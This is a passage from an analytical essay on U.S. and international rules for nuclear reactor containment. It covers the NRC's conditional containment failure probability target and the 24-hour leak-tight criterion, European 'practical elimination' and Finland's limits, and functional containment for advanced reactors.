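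The NRC's staff and the ACRS had already had a similar argument about molten fuel spraying out of a reactor vessel at high pressure. The staff wanted new designs to have both a system for lowering the pressure before the vessel broke and a space under the vessel shaped to catch the debris. In its April 1990 letter, the ACRS called the event extremely improbable and saw no need for two defenses. The staff still insisted on both in SECY-93-087, an April 1993 policy paper that Ward (2010) sent to the power company Luminant in *2010-10-01 Request for Clarifying Conf Call*. They wrote that some questions about depressurization, such as when operators would start it, "may never be totally resolved", and that the shaped space would cost little or nothing extra. Insisting on both defenses was a structuralist conclusion, but the staff reached it partly by rationalist means, since they were compensating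 for a specific uncertainty at a known cost.

Sorensen and his co-authors did not think the two schools were generally in conflict. Both respond to uncertainty, and neither has a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough defense in depth. The schools differ over whether defense in depth or risk analysis comes first. As a practical compromise, the paper proposed a structuralist approach at the top level, with separate goals for CDF and for LERF or CCFP, and a rationalist approach for individual systems. But Sorensen and his co-authors had little doubt that the rationalist model would give the stronger theoretical foundation once PRA could handle most of the phenomena that matter.

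According to the committee's letter, a CCFP of about 0.5 is generally enough to meet the NRC's goal for prompt deaths at a plant with a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year. That is five times the figure the committee had recommended in 1987. The committee added that if the NRC were rationalist at every level, a plant could conceivably meet the LERF objectives "without a containment".

To judge whether a CCFP of 0.5 was good enough, the committee wanted limits on CDF, LERF and the uncertainty in LERF that comes from gaps in knowledge. If that uncertainty was too large, the designer would have to improve the containment or reduce LERF until the uncertainty became acceptable. The further the average LERF fell below its limit, the more uncertainty the committee would tolerate. This is the total-risk side's best answer to the 1980 argument that the calculated frequencies may be wrong, because it requires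 a plant with more uncertain estimates to achieve a lower average LERF.

Kress said in 2000 that a limit on defense in depth requires a figure for every uncertainty, and that experts would have to estimate the uncertainties that a PRA does not quantify. He also said that no equation could determine how to divide the reduction in risk between prevention and mitigation, which was "a matter of policy". The NRC's *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* is more cautious about quantifying uncertainty, and says that assigning probabilities to a model's inadequacies would in some cases mean relying too heavily on expert judgment.

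In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Risk-Informed Design Guidance for Gen IV Reactors*, Apostolakis (2006) gave an example of how the schools can disagree about an actual design. The MIT team tried several emergency cooling systems for a gas-cooled reactor, aiming for a chance of core damage below 1 in 100 after a loss of coolant. A version with one diesel generator, one battery and two full-size cooling loops met the goal, with a chance of about 1 in 430. But it failed the NRC's fixed criterion, which requires the cooling to work even if the largest pipe breaks, the grid fails and one further component fails. Adding a second battery satisfied the criterion but lowered the chance only to about 1 in 600. Apostolakis asked whether such criteria were an "unnecessary regulatory burden".

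The same exercise also offers some support for the structuralist view. Adding a third cooling loop barely changed the calculated risk, because the team assumed that a shared fault would often disable all the loops together. The team had no quantitative guidance on how that assumption should change with the design, and it lacked data suited to gas-cooled reactors. The margin below the goal was therefore less certain than the figure of 1 in 430 suggests.

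Apostolakis had already expressed doubts of his own in 2002, when the NRC was dealing with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Corrosion had made a hole in the reactor vessel there, leaving only a thin layer of steel, never designed for the purpose, to hold back the pressure. At an NRC meeting, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan suggested that the agency's risk calculations might rate this as a minor event. Apostolakis answered that, if so, something was wrong with the method, and that he was "not sure how rationalist I am any more".

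### How better prevention can fail a design

As the example plant showed, preventing accidents that the containment handles well can raise the CCFP. The CCFP can also fall while the plant becomes more dangerous. The table compares the original plant with two variants that change only the frequency of sequence A and keep the bypass, sequence B, the same. Frequencies are per million years of operation.

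| | Original plant | A ten times rarer | A more than twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage from A | 9 | 0.9 | 20 |
| Core damage from B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total core damage (CDF) | 10 | 1.9 | 21 |
| Releases | 0.95 | 0.545 | 1.5 |
| CCFP | 0.095 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Meets a limit of 0.1? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the middle column, engineers have cut releases by 43 percent and made nothing worse, yet the plant does not meet the CCFP limit. In the last column, releases are 58 percent more frequent than at the original plant, but the CCFP is the lowest of the three. If sequence B stays as it is, the plant can meet the limit only if sequence A damages the core at least 8 times in a million years. The original plant's figure is 9, so engineers could reduce the frequency of sequence A by only about a tenth before the plant failed to meet the limit.

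The fault is a general one. If $f_i$ is the frequency of a sequence and $c_i$ the probability that containment fails in it, a small change in $f_i$ has these effects:

$$\frac{\partial\,(\text{release frequency})}{\partial f_i}=c_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{CCFP}}{\partial f_i}=\frac{c_i-\text{CCFP}}{\text{CDF}}$$

The first expression is never negative, so making an accident rarer can only reduce releases or leave them unchanged. The second is negative whenever $c_i$ is smaller than the CCFP, meaning that the containment is less likely to fail in that accident than on average. Preventing such an accident therefore raises the CCFP. At most plants these accidents are the frequent ones, so engineers very much want to prevent them.

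The ratio is sound in other respects. Anything that lowers $c_i$, such as a better spray system or more reliable valves, lowers both the CCFP and the release frequency. For two designs with the same CDF, the CCFP and the release frequency also give the same ranking. The CCFP is misleading when used to compare plants, or versions of one plant, that differ in prevention.

Bypass now causes 92 percent of the releases, so the engineers should work on the valves, and a supporter of the target could say that the 0.29 is useful because it reveals this. To get back to 0.1, the engineers would have to make sequence B about nine times rarer, or raise the operators' success in closing the leak from 50 percent to about 86 percent. But the valves were just as unreliable when the plant had a CCFP of 0.095 and met the target. The weakness showed up in the CCFP only because somebody improved a different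 part of the plant.

### Which failures and which accidents count

Even a regulator who never compared plants would have to decide which containment failures to count, as the widely different figures for Surry and Zion showed. The committee did not specify which failures it was counting in its 1999 example. A CDF of 1 in 10,000 multiplied by a CCFP of 0.5 gives 5 releases in 100,000 years, but the committee also wrote that a LERF of 1 in 100,000 adequately represents the goal for prompt deaths. These figures are consistent only if no more than one containment failure in five leads to a large early release.

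In 1990 the ACRS complained that CCFP was imprecisely defined. It later found the staff's engineering alternative "difficult to interpret" as well, but was willing to accept the staff's approach if a suitable regulatory guide came out in time. Brookhaven National Laboratory was helping with the guide. Late failures were still in dispute in 2002, when Apostolakis told the commissioners that industry representatives had resisted adding them to the official measures of risk.

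Which accidents are counted matters as much. Both General Electric's promise and the staff's goal in SECY-93-087 covered only "credible" core damage sequences. If analysts at the example plant decide that sequence B, expected once in a million years, is too rare to be credible, the CCFP drops from 0.095 to 0.05. The plant then looks almost twice as good, although nothing about it has changed. The staff also had no common rule for containment bypass and planned to handle it separately with each vendor.

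In *A Risk Informed Defense-in-Depth Framework For Existing and Advanced Reactors*, Fleming and Silady objected that decisions about what is credible rest on "unverified, qualitative judgments". They pointed out that PRAs of American water-cooled reactors gave core damage frequencies from about 1 in a million to more than 1 in 10,000 per year. Engineers had treated the accidents behind these frequencies as incredible, yet the frequencies were much higher than any reasonable estimate for one of the standard accidents that plants had to be designed for, in which a large pipe breaks completely and both the grid and a set of safety equipment fail.

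Whether a plant meets the CCFP goal can also depend on whether analysts include earthquakes. In 1993 the staff reported that General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor had met the goal of 0.1 "for internal events", meaning accidents that start with a fault inside the plant. Suppose earthquakes would damage the core of the example plant twice in a million years and the containment would fail in half of those cases. Including them would raise the plant's CCFP from 0.095 for internal events alone to 0.16, which is above the goal.

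A wider analysis can also make a plant look better. If earthquakes damaged the core 10 times in a million years but the containment failed in only one in twenty of those accidents, including them would lower the CCFP to 0.07. The release frequency would rise in both examples, to 1.95 in a million years in the first and 1.45 in the second, as it should when analysts find an additional danger.

### The accidents left over at a very safe plant

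The staff described another limitation in SECY-93-087, writing that the containment's ability to withstand events of even lower probability "becomes less clear" as designers reduce the core damage frequency. Designers first address the accidents they understand best, such as a failed pump or the loss of the grid. The remaining accidents are increasingly bypasses, extreme earthquakes and combinations of failures. There is little experience with these, and whatever damages the core may also damage the containment.

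The example plant shows how this affects the ratio. Suppose sequence B could lead to a release in anywhere from 20 to 80 percent of cases. The original plant's CCFP is then between 0.065 and 0.125. After the engineers make sequence A ten times rarer, the CCFP is between 0.13 and 0.44. The range is wider because B now makes up more than half of the core damage, even though the uncertainty about B is unchanged. The range for release frequency is still 0.6 releases per million years wide, and both ends are lower than before.

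The staff also mentioned the general uncertainty of PRA and, in particular, doubts about whether water could cool molten core debris. They concluded that fixed engineering calculations should accompany the CCFP. They retained the CCFP because they believed it kept a balance between prevention and mitigation "in spite of its limitations".

Fleming and Silady give a reason for caring about the balance between prevention and mitigation that does not depend on the number 0.1. The three barriers in a reactor are not independent. An accident that damages the core has almost always opened the cooling system as well, so protection then depends almost entirely on the containment. Yet none of the containments at existing American plants was specifically designed for severe core damage. Their ability to cope with it came from the safety margins that engineers had allowed for lesser accidents, and it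 varied widely between containment types.

Their observation is a reason not to treat the layers as interchangeable, because a designer who economizes on the containment weakens the only barrier likely to be working. It is also a reason not to set a simple CCFP target, because the odds of containment failure depend so heavily on how the accident began. According to an NRC history of defense in depth, speakers at an international workshop in 2013 agreed that independence among barriers is critical and that prevention and mitigation are both essential. They also acknowledged that rare events capable of breaching every layer do occur.

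### Which faults survive the replies

The simplest reply to the arithmetic is to report CDF and release frequency beside the CCFP. The full table above shows that the middle plant is the safest. CCFP is release frequency divided by CDF, so it adds no information to the other two, though it can still draw attention to a lopsided design. But the NRC still has to decide which measure to use when release frequency and CCFP favor different plants. If it always uses release frequency, it has in effect adopted the total-risk view, and if it sometimes uses the CCFP instead, it may reject the safer plant.

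The commissioners treated 0.1 as guidance, which avoids that rejection. A reviewer can ask the engineers about the bypass valves and then approve the plant with a CCFP of 0.29. The staff wrote in 1993 that they had taken care not to let the CCFP upset the balance between prevention and mitigation, and they gave no example of a preventive improvement that it had blocked. A company that has publicly promised a CCFP below 0.1 still has a reason to prefer designs that achieve it, but this is a much smaller problem than a binding limit would create.

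The most useful reply is to examine the accident sequences one at a time. The containment fails in 5 percent of type A accidents and 50 percent of type B, however often each happens, so better prevention does not change these figures. Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, observed that a regulator evaluating a design learns more from the accident scenarios than from a low total LERF. It is harder to set a limit this way. A bypass sequence will exceed almost any limit on containment failure, so the regulator has to excuse those that are rare enough, and must again decide which accidents are credible. Analysts could also merge A and B into one group and report 9.5 percent for both.

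Definitions are the easiest part to fix. The NRC could specify which leaks count, how late a failure can occur and still count, and whether the calculation includes earthquakes. It would still have to choose between a broad definition, which covers contaminated land and late releases, and a narrow one aimed at prompt deaths, but a clear choice would let everyone calculate the same thing.

No definition can settle which accidents are credible, because someone must still estimate frequencies near even a precise cutoff. The total-risk view has the same weakness. If analysts wrongly leave out sequence B, the calculated release frequency falls from 0.95 to 0.45 per million years, so the plant looks about twice as safe by either measure. Both measures also need an analysis that follows accidents beyond core damage. In 2002 Apostolakis could not understand why the industry still lacked a good Level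 2 PRA for every reactor. Kee and Johnson suggest a reason. They estimated that maintaining a PRA costs about $1 million a year for a site with two reactors, and they saw little incentive for owners to pay for more than the law required.

None of these replies resolves the problem the staff admitted with very rare accidents, because it is a lack of knowledge rather than a flaw in a formula. The problem weakens the CCFP most at the plants with the best prevention. It does not show that the containment matters less at those plants, since a very low CDF may be wrong.

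Fixing the weights would remove the arithmetic fault. If the NRC always assumed nine accidents like A for each one like B, the original plant and both variants would score 0.095, and only a change to the containment or to the operators' response would alter the score. Pilch, Allen and Klamerus did something similar when they tested the Westinghouse containments against a common set of four scenarios. But such a score would no longer reflect the accidents a particular plant is likely to have, and the regulator would have to decide in advance which accidents every containment should withstand.

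## The case for fixed engineering requirements: 24-hour containment and practical elimination

Since the early 1960s, American regulators have decided in advance what a containment must withstand. They knew then that a core could melt but not what the molten material would do to the building, so they used the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, which fills the containment with steam, as a substitute. *Proposed Criteria to Accommodate Severe Accidents in Containment Design* (1991), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, objected that this was still the basis for containment design after a decade of research on melting cores. The committee wanted the NRC to write eight kinds of load into its regulations: the pipe break, steam explosions, burning or detonating hydrogen, direct contact with molten core material, a high-pressure spray of that material,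 its attack on concrete, the slow rise in pressure from decay heat, and temperatures high enough to damage seals.

On this view, the regulator specifies the loads, the designer shows that the building survives them, and a PRA serves as a check. The committee still supported its one-in-ten CCFP as guidance for the staff who would write the rules. But it conceded that if every risk calculation were accurate, only the overall safety goals would matter and a separate containment standard would be inappropriate.

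Fixed loads also leave a company fewer ways to adjust the result. In January 1990 the NRC's staff reported that Combustion Engineering expected its System 80+ design to meet the CCFP objective on certain assumptions. The company would count only sequences with a frequency above 1 in a million per year. It would also ignore any earthquake or other external event that both damaged the core and broke the containment, if its frequency was below 1 in 100,000 per year. The staff had proposed that same frequency as the limit for core damage from internal and external events together at a future plant, so the calculation could leave out an event that defeated both layers almost that often.

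The staff's treatment of hydrogen shows how a fixed load works. Research for the NRC suggested that 40 to 95 percent of the zirconium cladding might react with steam inside the reactor vessel. If the core melted through and water cooled the debris within an hour or two, reactions outside the vessel would add less than another 25 percent. The staff settled on 100 percent, so a new design had to cope with the hydrogen from all the cladding around the fuel. It had to either keep the hydrogen concentration in the containment to no more than 10 percent or fill the building with a gas in which hydrogen cannot burn. EPRI had proposed 75 percent of the cladding and a concentration of 13 percent. With a fixed load, the designer does not need to know how likely a fire is. But 100 percent is a judgment, since a core that kept eroding dry concrete could produce more hydrogen.

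In its *Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Severe Accident Plant Performance Criteria* (1992), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised that cost-benefit analysis should have little influence on a new containment rule, because any estimate of the benefit would be highly conjectural. The committee called containment an "arbitrary, judgment-based requirement" that nobody could fully quantify. A supporter of the total-risk view would reply that nobody can show a requirement is excessive without quantifying its benefit.

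### Leak-tight for about a day

The staff's best-known fixed requirement is that the containment remain a reliable, leak-tight barrier for approximately 24 hours after core damage begins, under "the more likely severe accident challenges". After that it must still prevent an uncontrolled release. The staff offered an earlier version in 1990 as an alternative to a CCFP of 0.1. That version called for a minimum of 24 hours and did not mention the more likely accidents, although the staff meant it to cover only credible ones. SECY-93-087, the 1993 paper that Ward forwarded, recommended the requirement for passive reactors such as Westinghouse's AP600, which rely on gravity, natural circulation and stored water where older plants use pumps. The commissioners approved it that July.

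Engineers check this by calculating the stress in the containment wall and comparing it with a limit in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers code. For steel containments the limit is Service Level C, which covers rare emergencies after which the owner may have to take the equipment out of service for inspection or repair. This limit is close to the yield point, where steel begins to stretch permanently. The corresponding limit for concrete containments is the Factored Load Category.

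A containment wall can stretch well past its yield point before it bursts. Structural steel yields at a strain of about 0.1 to 0.2 percent. According to the NRC's *Containment Structural Integrity Evaluation for Internal Pressure Loadings Above Design-Basis Pressure* (2010), model steel containments stretched by 2 to 3 percent before they failed, and reinforced concrete ones by 1.5 to 2 percent. Hatches and pipe openings concentrate strain more in real buildings than they did in the models, so the NRC's simplified method for estimating the ultimate pressure limits strain to 1.5 percent for steel and 1 percent for reinforced concrete.

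The containment building can leak before it breaks, because seals and gaskets may fail in the heat while the wall is still sound. The NRC therefore expects designers to calculate that leakage separately. The term "leak-tight" has always allowed for some leakage. NRC guidance suggested a rate of 0.1 percent of the containment's volume per day, and in 1991 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought 1 percent might be more appropriate, given what researchers had learned about severe accidents.

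### Steel and concrete compared

At first the criterion did not cover concrete containments. Taylor (1992), in *The Containment Performance Goal, External Events Sequences*, told the commissioners that Service Level C applied only to metal ones and that the staff were working on an equivalent for concrete. If the two materials had very different reserves beyond their code limits, the same rule would be much stricter for one kind of containment than for the other.

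*Containment performance of prototypical reactor containments subjected to severe accident conditions*, a Sandia National Laboratories study by Klamerus, compared six hypothetical containments with the same internal volume and design pressure, so that any difference in their margins would come from the material and form of construction. It compared three pressures for each containment: the design pressure, the pressure at which the stress exceeds Service Level C or the yield point, and the ultimate pressure, at which the containment fails. The margin from design pressure to yield was similar for steel and concrete. The margin to failure was slightly larger for steel but still comparable.

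Klamerus also calculated a CCFP for each building and got less than 0.02 every time, a fifth of the NRC's objective. The calculation compared an upper-bound load curve, taken from the studies of molten fuel spraying out at high pressure, with the strength of the plain wall away from hatches and pipe openings. It left out bypass and melting through the floor. The study is therefore good evidence that a containment built to the code has reserve strength in either material, but much weaker evidence about how often such a containment would fail in a real mix of accidents.

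### Why 24 hours, and what may happen afterwards

The staff based the 24-hour period on radioactive decay. They reasoned in 1990 that after a day the material still airborne in the containment would be mainly noble gases and iodine. These should have decayed enough that, under realistic assumptions, operators could vent the building in a controlled way and keep doses within the NRC's siting limits.

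The benefit of a day's delay varies greatly between radioactive substances. Krypton-88, a noble gas with a half-life of under three hours, falls to less than half a percent of its original amount in a day. Iodine-131, with a half-life of eight days, loses only about 8 percent. Caesium-137, which causes most of the long-term contamination of land, has a half-life of 30 years and loses practically nothing. A day's delay still helps with caesium by giving the sprays time to work and people time to leave.

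The staff wanted the containment to hold for the first day by relying, as far as practicable, on its own strength and on passive features such as pools of water. After that, the designer could rely on controlled venting, on additional cooling systems of a different type, or on repairs to the normal cooling if there was enough time, for example 48 hours. Under the 2010 guide, the designer can demonstrate that the containment still works after the first day by showing that pressure and temperature never exceed their first-day peaks, that the stresses remain within the code limit, or that the calculated release meets the site's dose criteria.

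The time limit adds most to a CCFP when the containment has a vent. General Electric calculated a CCFP of about 0.5 for the ABWR without a vent and about 0.06 with one, while the core damage frequency hardly changed. The company and the staff had defined containment failure as an *uncontrollable* leak, so a release through the vent did not count. The vent therefore prevented containment failure in roughly 44 percent of core damage accidents, but those accidents might still involve a deliberate release. This is an improvement because the building does not burst and the gas comes from above a pool of water that traps much of the radioactive material. Still, people outside may receive a dose in accidents that count as successes under the CCFP. The 24-hour criterion addresses this by distinguishing a vent that opens on the first day from one that opens later. EPRI disliked vents altogether and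 told the staff that vents were potentially unworkable.

### Which accidents the containment has to survive

In *Issues Pertaining to Evolutionary and Passive Light Water Reactors* (1992), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted Service Level C as a reasonable limit once the load is known. But it considered the criterion "essentially meaningless" without a known load, and the load is hard to determine. The pressure after a core melt depends on how much hydrogen forms, how much concrete the debris consumes and whether water can cool the debris. The staff had left each applicant to define these challenges. The committee thought the criterion would work better as a complement to the CCFP than as a substitute for it.

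EPRI filled some of the gap with a list of 23 challenges to containment and ways it could fail. The staff judged the list complete, which is a strong claim about accidents nobody has seen. The committee had warned in 1991 that a containment designed narrowly for a specific set of accidents might not cope with an unexpected one. The committee's eight loads were also a list, but they described physical effects instead of accident scenarios, so the building might still withstand an accident that no analyst had foreseen.

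The term "more likely" also needed a definition. The NRC's 2010 guide gives an example of an acceptable one, in which analysts rank the sequences by their contribution to core damage frequency and analyze those that make up at least 90 percent of the total. At plant X in the earlier example, sequence A accounts for exactly 90 percent, so the analysts could leave out the bypass sequence, B, which causes more than half of the releases. Even if they included B, a pressure calculation would not reveal the faulty valves, and the NRC reviews bypass separately. If engineers then made A ten times rarer, it would account for only 47 percent of core damage, and the analysts would have to add B to reach 90 percent. Better prevention therefore changes which sequences the fixed criterion covers, much as it changes the CCFP.

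The 90 percent figure also leads back to one in ten. Let $q$ be the share of core damage frequency that the analysis covers, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the containment fails in a covered accident even though it passed the test. If the containment failed in every accident outside the analysis, then

$$\text{CCFP}= q\,\varepsilon+(1-q)$$

With $q=0.9$, this gives 0.1 if $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and 0.118 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, Klamerus's upper figure. The real CCFP should be lower, because the containment would survive some of the remaining accidents. A designer who passes the fixed test on these terms has come close to meeting the probabilistic objective as well, whether or not the NRC's staff intended the match.

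### Practical elimination in the European and international rules

European regulators concentrated on the rare accidents that could defeat even a good containment. French and German experts developed the idea of practical elimination in the 1990s while preparing safety guidelines for the EPR. To practically eliminate a release sequence, a designer must show that it is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

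In its 2016 design requirements, SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that publishes nuclear safety standards, says designers must practically eliminate accident sequences that could lead to an early or large release. A release is early if people outside the plant would need protection but probably could not get all of it in time, and large if protective measures limited in area and duration would not be enough to protect them.

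The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) had adopted a similar objective for new plants in 2010 and added a standard for the core melts that remain possible. After such an accident, nobody should have to move away permanently, and emergency evacuation should be unnecessary except in the immediate vicinity of the plant. Sheltering should be limited, and there should be no long-term restrictions on food. The designer therefore has to show both that the worst accidents are excluded and that the containment can cope with the others.

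The European Union put the objective into law with Directive 2014/87/Euratom, adopted after the Fukushima accident. Under Article 8a, member states must set nuclear installations the objective of preventing accidents and, if one happens, avoiding both early releases that leave too little time for emergency measures and large releases that require protective measures with no limit in area or time. The objective applies in full to installations that received their first construction license after 14 August 2014. For older ones, it is a reference for reasonably practicable improvements. The article gives no probability and does not use the term "practical elimination", so national regulators decide what counts as proof that the objective is met.

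### How a designer makes the case

The work starts with a list of sequences that could cause an early or large release. In 2024 the IAEA published a guide, SSG-88, on practical elimination and on "design extension conditions", accidents more severe than those for which engineers traditionally designed a plant. It sorts the candidates into five groups:

- events that damage the core so violently that the containment fails soon afterwards, such as the bursting of the reactor vessel;
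- core melts that break the containment early;
- core melts that break it late;
- core melts in which the release bypasses the containment;
- severe damage to used fuel in a storage pool.

A CCFP does not cover the fuel pool at all, because it starts from damage to the core.

The designer then looks for ways to make each sequence impossible, usually by removing something it depends on. Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, so filling the containment with nitrogen rules out a hydrogen explosion. Even this proof holds only while the nitrogen is in place, and boiling water reactors with nitrogen-filled containments run with air in the containment for short periods around startup and shutdown.

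Designers cannot make many accident sequences physically impossible. For instance, no ordinary containment could reliably survive the sudden bursting of the reactor vessel. The argument that this accident is extremely unlikely depends on the quality of the steel, manufacturing controls, calculations of crack growth, and inspections throughout the plant's life. For other sequences, the designer can add equipment. The designer uses a PRA and the engineering evidence to argue that the sequences that are still possible are extremely unlikely, but only after taking these measures.

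The last step is harder than quoting a small average because it requires "high confidence." Suppose a regulator treated 1 in 10 million per year as extremely unlikely and wanted 95 percent confidence. If the uncertainty were as wide as in the NRC's earlier illustration, where the high estimate was ten times the median, the median could be no higher than 1 in 100 million per year. With wider uncertainty, the median would have to be even lower before the designer could dismiss the event.

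### Valves and a core catcher

The EPR's designers handled core melts at high and low pressure differently. To prevent molten fuel from spraying out at high pressure, the EPR has special depressurization valves in addition to its ordinary safety valves. Operators open these special valves once the core has begun to overheat badly, so the pressure drops before the vessel fails. The designers therefore treat the high-pressure accident as practically eliminated.

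The designers accept that a low-pressure core melt could happen and provide a core catcher for it. The molten core first collects in a pit below the vessel, where it mixes with a layer of concrete meant to be consumed. The concrete holds the melt in the pit until most of the material has arrived. The melt then breaks through a plug and runs down a channel into a wide, shallow room of about 170 square meters. Its arrival opens valves that let water flow in by gravity from a tank inside the containment, first through channels under the melt and then over the top. A thin layer with water on both sides cools much faster than a deep pool would. The catcher thus protects the concrete basemat and the long-term integrity of the containment.

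American designers had been applying a similar principle. EPRI proposed 0.02 square meters of floor per megawatt of heat the reactor produces. The NRC's staff asked for spreading space and a way to flood it, but neither endorsed nor disputed EPRI's figure. The EPR, which produces around 4,500 megawatts of heat, has almost twice as much floor per megawatt as EPRI proposed.

The valves make the high-pressure accident unlikely but not impossible. If, for illustration, the core would overheat at high pressure once in a million years and the valves would fail to open one time in a thousand, the accident would have a frequency of 1 in a billion per year. Multiplying these numbers is valid only if whatever damages the core does not also disable the valves or their power supply, and if the operators act in time. The ACRS raised the same problem with multiplying probabilities in 1980. An engineer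 can measure the floor area of the core catcher, but confidence in the valves depends on estimates of equipment and human reliability.

### Finland's numbers

Finland, which has an EPR at Olkiluoto, sets explicit frequency limits alongside its engineering rules. In guide YVL A.7, the Finnish regulator, STUK, requires a new plant to have a mean core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year. The mean frequency of a release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 must be below 5 in 10 million per year. One hundred terabecquerels is roughly a hundredth of the caesium-137 that the Fukushima reactors released into the air.

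Dividing the second limit by the first gives 0.05, so a plant at the core damage limit can have a large release in no more than one core damage accident in twenty. This is twice as strict as the NRC's one in ten, although the NRC's objective counts containment failures of any size. As with other limits on release frequency, the allowed ratio rises as prevention improves. Plant Y, with a core damage frequency of 1 in a million, could meet the Finnish release limit with a containment that failed in almost half of all core damage accidents. STUK partly addresses this by also requiring that sequences with early containment failure contribute only a small share of the core damage frequency, which is in effect a conditional target for early failure with no numerical value.

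### Whether probability returns under another name

Practical elimination still depends on probability estimates, at least for every sequence that physics cannot exclude. Someone has to decide how rare "extremely unlikely" is, and the evidence will include the same PRA that made the CCFP uncertain. This problem is worse here because these sequences are the rarest in the model. Analysts can also divide a sequence into smaller ones until each looks negligible, but 25 sequences at 2 in 100 million per year would add up to the entire Finnish limit of 5 in 10 million per year.

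In its 2013 report on new reactor designs, WENRA says that a designer may not claim practical elimination solely because a sequence falls below a general probability cutoff. Even when the estimate is very low, the designer has to add any further protection that is reasonably practicable. Suppose an inexpensive valve could prevent a bypass sequence with a frequency of 1 in 100 million per year. A simple cutoff would allow the designer to ignore the sequence, but under WENRA's approach the designer would add the valve and use the probability to check the result. The regulator still has to judge what is reasonably practicable, and cost enters that judgment at some point, but a mistake in the PRA does less damage when the valve is already there.

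WENRA published more detailed expectations in 2019. Like them, the IAEA's 2024 guide puts engineering measures first and uses probability as support. Neither sets a number that all regulators must use, so two countries could apply the same international text to the same design and disagree about whether the design practically eliminates an accident sequence.

### Late releases

The older French and German guidelines called for eliminating large early releases, which would have left late ones to other rules. WENRA and the IAEA changed the wording to early *or* large, so a sequence that contaminates a wide area a week after the accident must also be practically eliminated. As written, this requirement is broader than the LERF limits that the NRC uses for operating plants. It also covers caesium, which a 24-hour delay hardly reduces.

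Late failures are harder to exclude by design alone. The EPR's core catcher floods the melt without pumps, but steam from the boiling water raises the containment pressure, so operators need a cooling system running within about a day. That system needs electricity and a place to discharge heat for weeks. A designer can provide two separate systems with their own generators, but an earthquake or flood might disable both. The case for excluding late failure then depends on people having time to bring in replacements. In SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1), the IAEA therefore requires designs to include features that let crews connect mobile equipment and restore heat removal from the containment.

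## The case for several barriers instead of one containment building

The rules described so far, whether they set a probability or a fixed load, are based on a reactor whose fuel melts when it loses its water and a building that has to hold the steam. Companies developing reactors cooled by gas, liquid sodium or molten salt argue that this does not describe their plants. They want the NRC to judge a plant by how much radioactive material escapes past all of its barriers together, and to let the designer decide which barriers hold back most of it.

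The NRC staff's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background* explains that water-cooled plants need a strong containment building mainly because their coolant flashes to steam when a pipe breaks.

### Reactors without a clear core damage event

A typical gas-cooled design uses fuel particles about a millimeter across, each with a uranium kernel inside layers of carbon and silicon carbide. The particles do not melt in the accidents that designers expect. More of the coatings leak as the fuel gets hotter, so there is no clear point at which an intact core becomes a damaged one. The helium coolant is under pressure but carries little radioactive material early in an accident, so designers prefer to vent it rather than pay for a building that could hold it. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado that ran from 1979 to 1989, had a vented containment of this kind.

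Some molten-salt designs dissolve the fuel in the coolant, so the core is liquid in normal operation and "core melt" does not describe an accident. The salt stays near atmospheric pressure and retains many of the radioactive substances that form in it.

The argument is weaker for sodium-cooled reactors. Their fuel is solid and can melt, so an analyst can calculate a CDF for them. But after the core is damaged, a pool of sodium can absorb a great deal of heat without producing vapor that would burst a building, because sodium boils at about 880 degrees Celsius, far above its working temperature. Sodium does burn in air, a hazard that water-cooled reactors lack.

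A CCFP has to be conditional on a defined event, and in April 2018 the ACRS discussed which event to use. In the NRC's transcript, *652nd Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2018), Dana Powers called core damage the "faux pas" in looking at unusual reactors. He thought everyone should talk about releases of radioactive material and argue about which boundary to measure them at. William Reckley of the NRC's staff replied that designers could choose the central event themselves. His own choice was an "unplanned migration" of radioactive material out of its normal place. Jose March-Leuba, another member, said that whether a containment counts as prevention or mitigation was partly semantics, and Reckley agreed that it was "an accounting measure".

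The barrier from which an analyst starts counting doesn't affect the release frequency, but it can greatly change the conditional probability of a release. Suppose that in a million years of operation, material leaks from the fuel 100 times, gets past the coolant boundary 4 times and reaches the outside once. The conditional probability is 1 in 100 counting from the fuel and 1 in 4 counting from the coolant boundary, so the plant would meet a target of 1 in 10 only if the analyst counted from the fuel.

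### From a leak-tight building to a set of barriers

The idea of judging containment by its function dates back to at least 1965, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in a history written for the Atomic Energy Commission, defined reactor containment as all the structures, systems and devices that reliably reduce a release by some specified amount. The laboratory added that containment need not be absolute.

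The NRC took decades to act on the idea. In 1993 the commissioners agreed to judge advanced designs by how well their containments performed, with the 24-hour criterion among the tests. In 2003 the staff asked them to accept a building that could not hold pressure, provided it met performance requirements. The commissioners refused because they had too little information, and told the staff to develop the requirements first. In April 2018 the staff published a guide with design criteria that allowed a set of barriers for gas-cooled reactors, subject to a policy decision by the commissioners. The guide's criteria for sodium-cooled reactors still included a "low-leakage, pressure-retaining structure".

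In September 2018 the NRC staff asked the commissioners to extend the gas-reactor approach to every design not cooled by water, and the commissioners approved it that December. The staff's paper, SECY-18-0096, *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors*, defines a functional containment as a barrier, or a set of barriers, that keeps releases of radioactive material small. The building around the reactor may be one of the barriers, but it need not be if the others retain enough material. It may still have to withstand floods, high winds or an aircraft crash.

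The NRC staff's economic argument follows the total-risk view. Their enclosure *Functional Containment Performance Criteria* describes a developer choosing between more fuel tests, additional cooling systems and a pressure-retaining building. If the NRC required the building in every case, the developer would gain much less from improving the fuel or preventing it from overheating. The commissioners recognized in 1990 that a CCFP limit could have a similar effect.

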